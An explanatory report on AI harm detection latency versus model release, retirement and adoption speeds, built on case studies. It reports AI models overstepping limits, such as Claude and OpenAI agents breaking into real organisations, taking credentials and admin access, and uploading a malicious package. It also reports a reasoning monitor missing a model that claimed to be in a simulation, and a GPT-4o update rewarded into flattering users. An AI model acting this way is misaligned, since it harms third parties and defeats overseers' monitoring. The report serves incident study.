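# How quickly AI harms are detected compared with the speed of AI deployment

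## What does it mean to detect an AI harm quickly or slowly?

An AI harm is damage that an AI system causes, or helps to cause, to a person, an organisation or a society. For example, a driverless car hits a pedestrian, or a chatbot invents a refund policy and a customer loses money by relying on it. Several public databases collect such incidents, mostly from news reports. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged three of these databases in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

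The speed of detection matters because AI systems spread and change quickly. A developer can release a new model to millions of people in a day and replace it within months. If a harm comes to light a year after release, many people may have used the model by then, and the developer may already have replaced it. That year includes both the time the harm took to arise and the time people took to notice it. Separating the two requires knowing when the model was released, when the harm arose, and when people noticed it.

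### One harm, date by date

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems while the company was testing their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this itself, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives nearly all the important dates.

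The *first exposure* is the first use in which the harm could occur, here a test run with an open path to the internet. The *first harm* occurred during such a run in April. The *first signal*, the earliest trace from which somebody could have learned of the harm, existed immediately, because the transcripts recorded what the model did. In some runs, the model even wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. Nobody noticed for about three months. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 old test runs for similar incidents, and it found three the next day. The date of *recognition*, when someone able to act knew of the harm, is therefore 24 July.

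Establishing the *link to AI* took no extra time in this case, because the evidence was in the models' transcripts. It often takes longer. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether a person or an AI agent broke in, and a doctor whose patient deteriorates may never learn that the patient had been taking advice from a chatbot.

*Response* is what people do about the harm. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. *Confirmation* is when a study or an investigation establishes that the AI system caused the harm. The transcripts left little doubt about that, though the account was the company's own, and Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The dates need not fall in a fixed order. Anthropic halted its tests a day before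 it identified any break-in, and a sensible response will often come well before confirmation.

These dates give three intervals. The *latent period* runs from first exposure until the harm exists, and here it was no longer than one test run. (Some epidemiologists call this the induction period and use "latent period" for the time when a disease exists but has not been noticed.) *Detection latency* runs from the first harm until someone able to act recognises it and links it to an AI system. Here it was between 85 and 114 days, a range because Anthropic gives only the month of the earliest break-in. The *reporting delay* runs from the incident to the first public or official report, and was six days longer than the detection latency.

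Health authorities routinely record dates of this kind. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one more day, and complete its early response within another seven. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand in 2024 and 2025, found that 1,109 of 1,299 health events (85%) met the seven-day target for detection. These definitions need some changes for AI. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, which covers five countries, defines the date of detection as the date any source or system first records the event. By that rule, the April break-ins would arguably count as detected on the day they happened, since the transcripts recorded them. For AI, detection latency therefore has to run until a person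 understands what the record means.

The five-country study is more helpful for dating harms with no obvious starting point. For a disease that is always present, it dates emergence from when cases rise above their usual level by a predetermined amount. A harm that builds up gradually across many users needs to be dated the same way. For practical purposes, it begins when the bad outcome becomes more frequent than its *background rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs without the AI system.

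For most AI harms, nobody has a full set of dates. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 of their incidents closely and could establish when the harm began for only 1,036. For the other 865, they used the date under which a database listed the incident, which is not enough on its own to calculate detection latency.

### How fast a harm acts and how fast people notice it

A *fast-acting harm* occurs within hours or days of the first use that causes it. A *slow-acting harm* takes months or years of use to build up. Some harms take weeks and fit neither description well. Fast-acting harms are sometimes noticed quickly, but not always. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by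 Sunday that something was wrong. A break-in is also a fast-acting harm, but Anthropic's first search missed one that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found this fourth incident in August 2026, about seven months after it happened in January.

| | Noticed soon | Noticed late |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast-acting** | An update makes ChatGPT flatter its users; OpenAI recognises the problem within days (April 2025). | A Claude model breaks into an outside organisation's machine in January 2026; Anthropic finds out in August. |
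| **Slow-acting** | Hypothetical: a hospital tests its doctors' unaided skills every month and catches a decline as soon as it is measurable. | Typical: a child becomes dependent on a chatbot over many months, and no single event prompts anyone to report it. |

As the hypothetical entry shows, noticing a slow-acting harm early would require someone to start measuring before the harm appears. Incident databases are little help with this. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the databases show acute events better than cumulative harms such as dependency or subtle persuasion. Finding few slow-acting harms in them is therefore weak evidence that such harms are rare.

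*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a formal account of how a sudden harm can go unnoticed for months. It defines a failure as detectable if at least one of the measurements an organisation currently runs on its system, such as error rates, test scores or alarms, leaves its normal range during the failure. If none does, the expected time to detection is infinite for as long as the set of measurements stays the same. The failure is then discovered only through a new monitor, a human audit, or damage that becomes visible somewhere else. Bajaj separates cases in which a suitable measurement was available but nobody had installed it from cases in which no available signal could have exposed the failure. The Claude break-ins look like the first kind, since a routine check of the logs for internet traffic would probably have caught them.

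Bajaj also sorts failures by how people discover them: immediate (an alarm within minutes), delayed (hours to days) and silent (weeks to months, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review). Of 36 public incidents, 53% were silent. I would not rely on that percentage, partly because one researcher picked the incidents and the paper's opening examples of "AI disasters" include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI.

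### Who is in a position to notice

Someone has to be looking in the right place to recognize a harm, and nobody monitors every place where signs of it could appear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signs of an incident are scattered across developers, cloud providers, customers and the people affected.

The developer has the transcripts and the usage data. It can run automatic filters on every exchange, pass suspicious ones to slower and more thorough checks, and search old logs. After the January break-in came to light, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. The developer cannot see what happens after the conversation ends, such as whether the user followed the advice and what came of it. It also tends to find only the problems it has built tests for. Before the flattering update went out, OpenAI's standard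 test results looked good, and none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an airline, knows more about outcomes. It has records of complaints, refunds and error rates from before and after it adopted the system. But it sees only its own customers, and it may struggle to tell whether outcomes changed because of the model or because of changes in its staff or business. Automatic monitoring does not solve these problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

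Users are the first to notice many fast-acting harms. When Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund rule that did not exist, nothing in the airline's system checked the claim, and the passenger took the matter to a tribunal. Users are much worse at noticing a harm when it is pleasant. OpenAI tested its update on a small group of users before launch, and they seemed to like it.

Third parties, who may never have used the system, can be victims without knowing it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Third parties can also find problems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an outside group, Nightingale Collective, discovered about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, where the agents had been sharing answers to a research task. OpenAI confirmed that the agents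 were its own. Outsiders could find the posts because they were public, but they have no comparable access to private conversations.

Some harms cannot be detected from any single case. If a chatbot slightly raises the risk of self-harm among its users, no individual case can prove it, because some of those people would have harmed themselves anyway. Finding such an effect requires comparing rates, which takes both the background rate and the *exposure*, meaning the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. Incident counts alone are not enough. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they depend on how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how readily people observe and report what happens. If cases double while use triples, the risk per conversation falls by a third, even though twice as many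 people come to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-harm incidents involving conversational AI have risen, but that use has risen faster. When the databases contain no incidents of some kind, Abraham and colleagues treat this as absence of evidence, since the harm may have escaped notice.

### Models, products and versions

To link a harm to AI, someone also has to establish which AI was involved. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a *model* as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure in which the computer combines them). It defines a *system* as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Union's AI Act likewise treats a model as an essential component of a system but not a system on its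 own. A *product* is a system that a company offers under a name, such as ChatGPT, including all the instructions, filters and tools around the model.

A *version* is one state of a model or product. Several versions often share one name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch without changing its name. When the company undid the update that made the model flatter users, it first changed the product by editing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A day later, it began restoring an earlier version of the model. Someone who complained about "GPT-4o" that week could have been using any of three versions.

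CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed cases from the AI Incident Database and concluded that safeguards aimed only at models could neglect harms that come from how organisations integrate a system or fail to supervise it. Replacing the model may not fix these harms.

Two further terms describe a model's age. A model is *superseded* once its developer has released a successor, whether or not the old one is still available. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, uses nearly the same definition and adds that supersession does not invalidate earlier results or make the successor better at a given task. A model is *retired* once its provider no longer serves it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses the same word, and requests to a retired model fail; OpenAI calls this state "shutdown". Both companies also label some models "deprecated", meaning that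 they still work but are due to be retired. Cloud companies that sell access to Claude models can set their own retirement schedules, so whether a model is retired depends on the provider. Retirement is more serious for research than supersession, because scientists can go on testing a superseded model but, as Anthropic acknowledges, lose access to a retired one.

A model can stay available long after its successor is released. Going by the dates in OpenAI's model names, GPT-5 was released on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 on 13 November, so GPT-5 was the current model for 98 days. OpenAI will shut GPT-5 down for outside developers on 11 December 2026, 491 days after its release.

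### Fast or slow compared with what

Whether a detection time is short or long depends on how long a model stays current and how long organisations take to adopt it. If a harm takes six months of use to build up and people recognise it three months later, they detect it nine months after first exposure. For a model on GPT-5's timetable, that would be about six months after its successor's release but about seven months before its retirement.

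The usefulness of that warning depends largely on how quickly organisations adopt the model. If most adopted it in its first weeks, much of the exposure has already happened. If adoption is slower, many organisations have yet to start or have only just begun using the superseded model, and the finding still applies to what those recent adopters are running.

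## How fast are AI models released, replaced and adopted by organisations?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each replace their main models roughly every two or three months, but usually keep the old ones available to developers for more than a year. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly, and in 2025 four in five EU enterprises did not use it. A harm that people recognise after six months may therefore come from a model that already has two or three successors, while many organisations have yet to start using AI.

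### Time between releases

The table below lists the main releases of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's column follows the numbered GPT models in OpenAI's *Changelog*, which runs to 5 November 2026. The column omits small, coding-only, image and speech models, and the separate "o" series. Google's column follows its most capable Gemini model, using dates from Google and, for the newest model, from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. We count a public preview as a release because exposure starts when outsiders can use the model.

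| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jan–Mar 2025** | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb) | | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) |
| **Apr–Jun 2025** | GPT-4.1 (14 Apr) | Opus 4 (22 May) | |
| **Jul–Sep 2025** | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug) | |
| **Oct–Dec 2025** | GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| **Jan–Mar 2026** | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
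| **Apr–Jun 2026** | GPT-5.5 (24 Apr) | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | |
| **Jul–Sep 2026** | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep) | Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep) | |
| **Oct–Nov 2026** | None by 5 Nov | Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) |

The 2026 release dates for Anthropic's models are inferred from their retirement dates. Anthropic promises an earliest retirement date for each new model, which appears to be exactly one year after release. For example, Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, and Google Cloud began offering it on 9 November 2026. Subtracting a year also gives a release date of 30 June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5, which matches the date in Iacono.

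The median time from one model to its successor is 56 days for OpenAI, 70 days for Claude Opus and 93 days for Google's top model. These medians come from only nine, seven and five intervals, and they depend on what counts as a successor. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol is a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, and leaving it out raises OpenAI's median to 66 days. Google's intervals range from 28 to 238 days, so its median is a poor guide to when the next model will arrive.

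Releases became more frequent during 2026. Up to early March, the average interval was 74 days for OpenAI and 86 for Claude Opus. Since then, it has been 52 and 57. (All these intervals include any time for which a developer deliberately held a model back.)

Developers release their cheaper models on separate schedules. The median interval between Anthropic's Sonnet models has been about 130 days, almost twice that for Opus. The median for Google's Flash models is 71 days, but Google released three of them within 43 days in the summer of 2026. The shortest interval was the week between OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and its release of GPT-6.1 Sol.

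At this pace, developers can release several new models before anyone discovers a harm, even one that happened instantly. When Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's machine, it had already released three later Opus models.

### How long old models stay available

Most superseded models remain available to developers for much longer than they were current. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025. Anthropic's *Release Notes* originally set the retirement for 22 October, but it took place on 28 October, 495 days after the date in the model's name. That is almost the same as the 491 days planned for GPT-5. A second version from October 2024, also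 called Claude Sonnet 3.5, lasted only 371 days.

Eight Claude models retired between January and November 2026. Measured the same way, their median service life was 412 days. Haiku 3 and Opus 3, both from early 2024, lasted longest, at 774 and 676 days. Models from 2025 lasted between 365 and 427 days, so service lives at Anthropic have become shorter. Anthropic's promised minimum of a year is a fairly good guide to when a model will retire. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 would retire no sooner than 5 August and Sonnet 4.5 no sooner than 29 September. Opus 4.1 retired on 5 August, and Sonnet 4.5 about two months after its earliest date.

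OpenAI keeps its models somewhat longer. On its current schedule, GPT-5.1 will have lasted 504 days, GPT-4.1 640 days, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 891 days. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. However, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice.

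Google's models vary most in how long they stay in service. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives Gemini 2.0 Flash 481 days, from February 2025 to June 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview only 111. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted 56 days before Google began redirecting requests to its successor. Google will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December 2026, 63 days after its release, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

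Models therefore vary widely in how much of their service life they spend as the current version. GPT-5 was current for 20% of its planned service life, GPT-5.1 for 6% (28 of 504 days) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for 84% (93 of 111 days). Someone who recognises a harm from GPT-5.1 six months after its release can still warn the developers using it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had already been withdrawn six months after its release, so it had no users left to warn, although its successor might share the problem.

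Announced shutdown dates can also change. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a team using both models in a live product expected them to be shut down on 17 June 2026 and noted that the available successors were still previews. By June, Google gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date. In September, it said the models were not deprecated but restricted them to existing users. It began rerouting requests for both on 1 December, nearly eighteen months after their stable release.

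### Removal from an app and removal for developers

All these service lives apply to developers, who reach a model through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send requests to it. Consumer apps often drop a model much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 13 February 2026, when the model accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic, according to the summary in *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). Developers can use it until 14 January 2027, eleven months later. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its app's menu on 15 May 2026, according to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, and retired it from the API on 30 November.

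This gap affects who is still exposed to a harm. When OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT, everyone still using it there moves to another model at once. But a company that built a customer-service bot on the same model may keep using it for most of another year, and its customers may have no way of knowing which model they are talking to.

Even for developers, a model may not have a single end date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, another post on Google's forum, a user found no shutdown date for the model on Google's developer platform but a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on its enterprise platform. OpenAI sometimes lets developers arrange dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its official shutdown.

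### Changes under an unchanged name

Developers can usually choose between a *fixed version*, a name that should always refer to the same model, and an *alias*, a name that the provider can switch to a newer model. Anthropic's dated model names are fixed versions. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" refers to a recent model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI set or updated that model on five dates between 5 May and 7 October 2026. Google switched its alias for the latest Flash model to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A company that uses an alias gets each new model automatically, including any new faults.

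*The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes a public agency that evaluates a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. Without a record of the exact version, the agency cannot tell whether the provider changed the model, its own test was faulty or the answers varied by chance. The article cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found that behaviour differed substantially, with some results improving and others getting worse.

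A model can still change after a customer chooses a fixed version. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault that had made them worse at understanding images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. In March, it had made a similar but smaller repair to GPT-5.4 and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

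Google redirects requests for models it has withdrawn to newer ones. Requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone there since 1 December. Anthropic lets requests to a retired model fail, which is more disruptive but at least lets the customer know that something has changed. Routing can also vary from one request to the next. Iacono cites Anthropic's report that requests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards could go to Opus 4.8.

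The providers announced all of these changes. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that a provider may also alter a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its instructions without telling anyone. Outsiders cannot reliably count unannounced changes, so release dates give only a lower limit on how often the systems people use change.

### How quickly firms take up AI

The best evidence on adoption comes from official surveys. Every year Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys enterprises with at least ten employees and counts those using at least one of a list of AI technologies, such as text mining, speech recognition or machine learning. The share rose from 8.0% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. Among enterprises with at least 250 employees, the 2025 share was much higher, at 55%.

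The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey also includes firms with fewer than ten employees. It originally asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and the share of firms using AI in this way rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 17%. Most of that jump probably reflects the new wording, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

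Both surveys measure whether a firm uses AI at all, but not which model it uses, how many of its staff use AI or how much of its work depends on AI. A firm where one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot can therefore count the same as a bank that screens every loan application with AI. The surveys also cannot show how long a particular model takes to spread.

If few EU enterprises gave up AI between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, about a third of those using it in 2025 had started within the previous year. A harm that takes a year of use to build up could not yet have appeared in most of these newer users. By the time it appeared, the models would have changed again. OpenAI released six main models in the year from August 2025.

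### Why organisations keep old models

An organisation adopting a model usually has to approve the supplier, check security and privacy, connect the model to its own software and test the result. If this takes six months, OpenAI will have released about three more models by the time the organisation goes live. The organisation's approval and tests apply to the model it chose, so switching to the newest one would mean repeating at least some of the work. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs before they switch.

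Procurement is also difficult because the evidence may not match the product. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* notes that a procurement team may compare reports from several vendors without realising that they describe different versions.

Providers cause some of the delay. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September 2026, but Google Cloud did not offer processing within Canada or Japan until 9 November, which matters to customers who must keep data in those countries. Customers who needed fine-tuning (further training on their own examples) had to wait until 20 November, when Google Cloud made it generally available. By then Google had released a successor, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and published guidance for moving to it from 3.8 Flash.

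Google also keeps older models in its own products. In November 2026 it added support for three Gemini 4 models to CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing software security flaws, but kept Gemini 3.8 Flash as the default. Researchers also use older models. Wolfrath's team, whose study covers papers published up to 2026, extracted its data with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Organisations eventually have to replace a model when its developer retires it, though not necessarily with the newest one. Make, a service for automating office tasks, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that date, and told them to switch to Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 fifteen days after the deadline, so customers who followed the advice were soon using a superseded model again. OpenAI likewise recommends that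 users of GPT-5.1 move to GPT-6 Sol, although GPT-6.1 Sol is already out.

An *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers, has no retirement date. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have or make them install the correction. A company that has built a downloaded model into its products would have to find and replace it itself, since no provider will switch it off. Open-weight models accounted for 12% of the model mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues found in biomedical abstracts.

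The table compares how fast AI models are released, replaced and adopted by organisations. A model's service life is how long it is available to developers through an API. For Claude and GPT models, this is counted from the date in the model's name.

| | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **Release interval** | OpenAI's main GPT models, median | 56 days |
| | Claude Opus, median | 70 days |
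| | Google's top Gemini model, median | 93 days |
| **Service life** | Claude models retired in 2026, median | 412 days |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 481 days |
| | GPT-5 (planned) | 491 days |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56 days |
| | Open-weight models | No fixed end |
| **Adoption time** | EU enterprises using AI, from 8% to 20% | 2 years (2023–2025) |
| | US firms using AI to produce goods or services, from 3.7% to about 10% | 2 years (2023–2025) |

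## How soon are fast-acting harms noticed?

People notice some fast-acting harms within two or three days and others only after half a year or more. The table below lists five cases from 2025 and 2026 with fairly clear dates. All five harms were fast-acting, so the range in the last column reflects how long people took to notice them.

| Case | First harm | Who noticed, and how | Days until noticed |
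|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flatters ChatGPT users | 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI, from user feedback and usage data | 2–3 |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, from automated monitoring | Up to 2 (9 until anyone linked it to OpenAI) |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people | Late December 2025 or earlier | People outside the company, from public posts | Probably days, but the start is uncertain |
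| Claude models break into three organisations | April 2026 (the earliest) | Anthropic, from a search of old transcripts | 85–114 |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside organisation | January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for outside reviewers | 182–242 |

The table can include only harms that somebody eventually noticed. Typical detection times are therefore probably longer than these cases suggest.

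### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It had checked the new version in four ways beforehand, and none of the checks produced a warning clear enough to stop the launch.

OpenAI's *offline evaluations* score the model's answers to fixed sets of questions outside the live product. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. In its safety tests, which can block a launch, OpenAI mainly checked for direct harms that a malicious user could cause. It also checked the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, but it had no launch test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

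The user trial was an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users of the new model seemed to like it. The only doubts came from some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length to judge whether it behaves as intended. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable trial results more weight than the testers' vague unease.

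Those numbers were not fully independent of the model's training. While training this version, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in it.

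OpenAI spent the two days after the launch monitoring usage, user feedback and other internal signals, and the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company does not say how much weight it gave each signal. Users could describe what was wrong in a complaint, whereas a thumbs-up showed only that somebody liked an answer. OpenAI had expected the update to be too subtle to need an announcement, so the first complaints were probably reactions to the model itself and not to news about it.

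The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, so hardly anyone can have had the faulty version for more than five days.

This harm was easy to notice because the model's behaviour changed abruptly and users could compare it with the version they had used earlier that week. The same flattery would have been harder to notice if it had increased gradually over a year of updates. OpenAI recognised a fault in the model, not necessarily harm to people. Its account gives no figure for users harmed, and any effect on mental health that takes months to develop could not have shown up in two days.

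### Break-ins that the victims missed

The three break-ins by Anthropic's models in the spring and summer of 2026 were also fast-acting, but the earliest went unnoticed for about three months. In the most serious case, a Claude model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. The organisations that Anthropic first contacted had noticed nothing. Weak defences may help explain this, since the models used only basic techniques, but one of the three victims was a security company.

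One part of the damage did get a quick response. A model had uploaded a malicious package to a public registry from which programmers install software, and the registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run it. The removal protected anyone who might have installed the package later, but it did not reveal that an AI model was attacking real organisations. The registry's staff learned that from Anthropic after the July review.

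Anthropic had real-time monitoring at the time but, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, had not applied it to these tests because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." The search took only a day, so almost all of the delay came before it began.

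Anthropic had released a successor to Opus 4.7, one of the models involved, 57 days before the discovery on 24 July. It released another new model, Opus 5, that same day.

The January break-in took even longer to find because the July search missed it. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, so it used AI agents to search the transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found that the search had left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained the January break-in, the fourth case. The company announced it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, between 221 and 251 days after it happened.

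Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else at least as severe. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's records contain no other break-in as bad as these. However, less serious ones could remain, and the review depended on Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

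That dependence matters because a false account can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the break-ins. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But one set of tools, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the case with the malicious package because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. This led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

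### The break-in that Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion into its own systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company's monitoring uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, and a combination of these warnings exposed the attack. When it published the disclosure, the company had worked out that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know which model the agent was using.

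News reports differ on how long the intrusion lasted. Bloomberg reported that it took "merely hours", according to Gallagher and colleagues, while the Reuters report in The Indian Express describes an agent running out of control in another company's network "for days". The two companies' own reports support the longer version. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives about two and a half days inside its systems, within a campaign of about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, that included activity elsewhere. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face first confused the two durations and later corrected its wording.

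OpenAI's technical report of 26 August also dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. According to the report, the agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. Accounts that give a shorter duration may reflect a stage like this one, but the whole intrusion took days.

Those 13 hours help explain why even a two-day delay was harmful. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off access on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness. To investigate, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first had to find a suitable model, because the commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data.

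OpenAI took longer to learn that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion, and had found an OpenAI server address during its investigation. The two companies therefore made the link by comparing their evidence, nine days after the agents first got in.

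In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate but could mislead, since the alert came three days after Hugging Face told the public and six days after the intrusion ended.

OpenAI had also received several earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents using internet access they were not supposed to have in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not realise how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They repaired the service and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July,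 but within a day agents were using the internet again.

These warnings came before the main intrusion, so acting on them could have prevented the harm. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Its report also describes smaller incidents on 13 and 26 May, when agents in other training runs used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion.

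The incident also overlapped with a product launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and 11 days before the company knew its models were involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part, although an internal research model did most of the damage. The public version has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test, so customers were not using the same system. Still, OpenAI decided to release the model without knowing what it would do in the test.

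### Grok's images of real people

People have used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) dates the first reports of this misuse to late 2025, but the date of the first such image is unclear.

A study by the research group AI Forensics gives the earliest firm dates. According to Computer Weekly, the study used 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and most of those people appeared to be women. Together with the reports of undressed images, this indicates that the misuse was already widespread by the turn of the year. However, 53% is not the rate of abuse, because minimal clothing does not by itself show a lack of consent.

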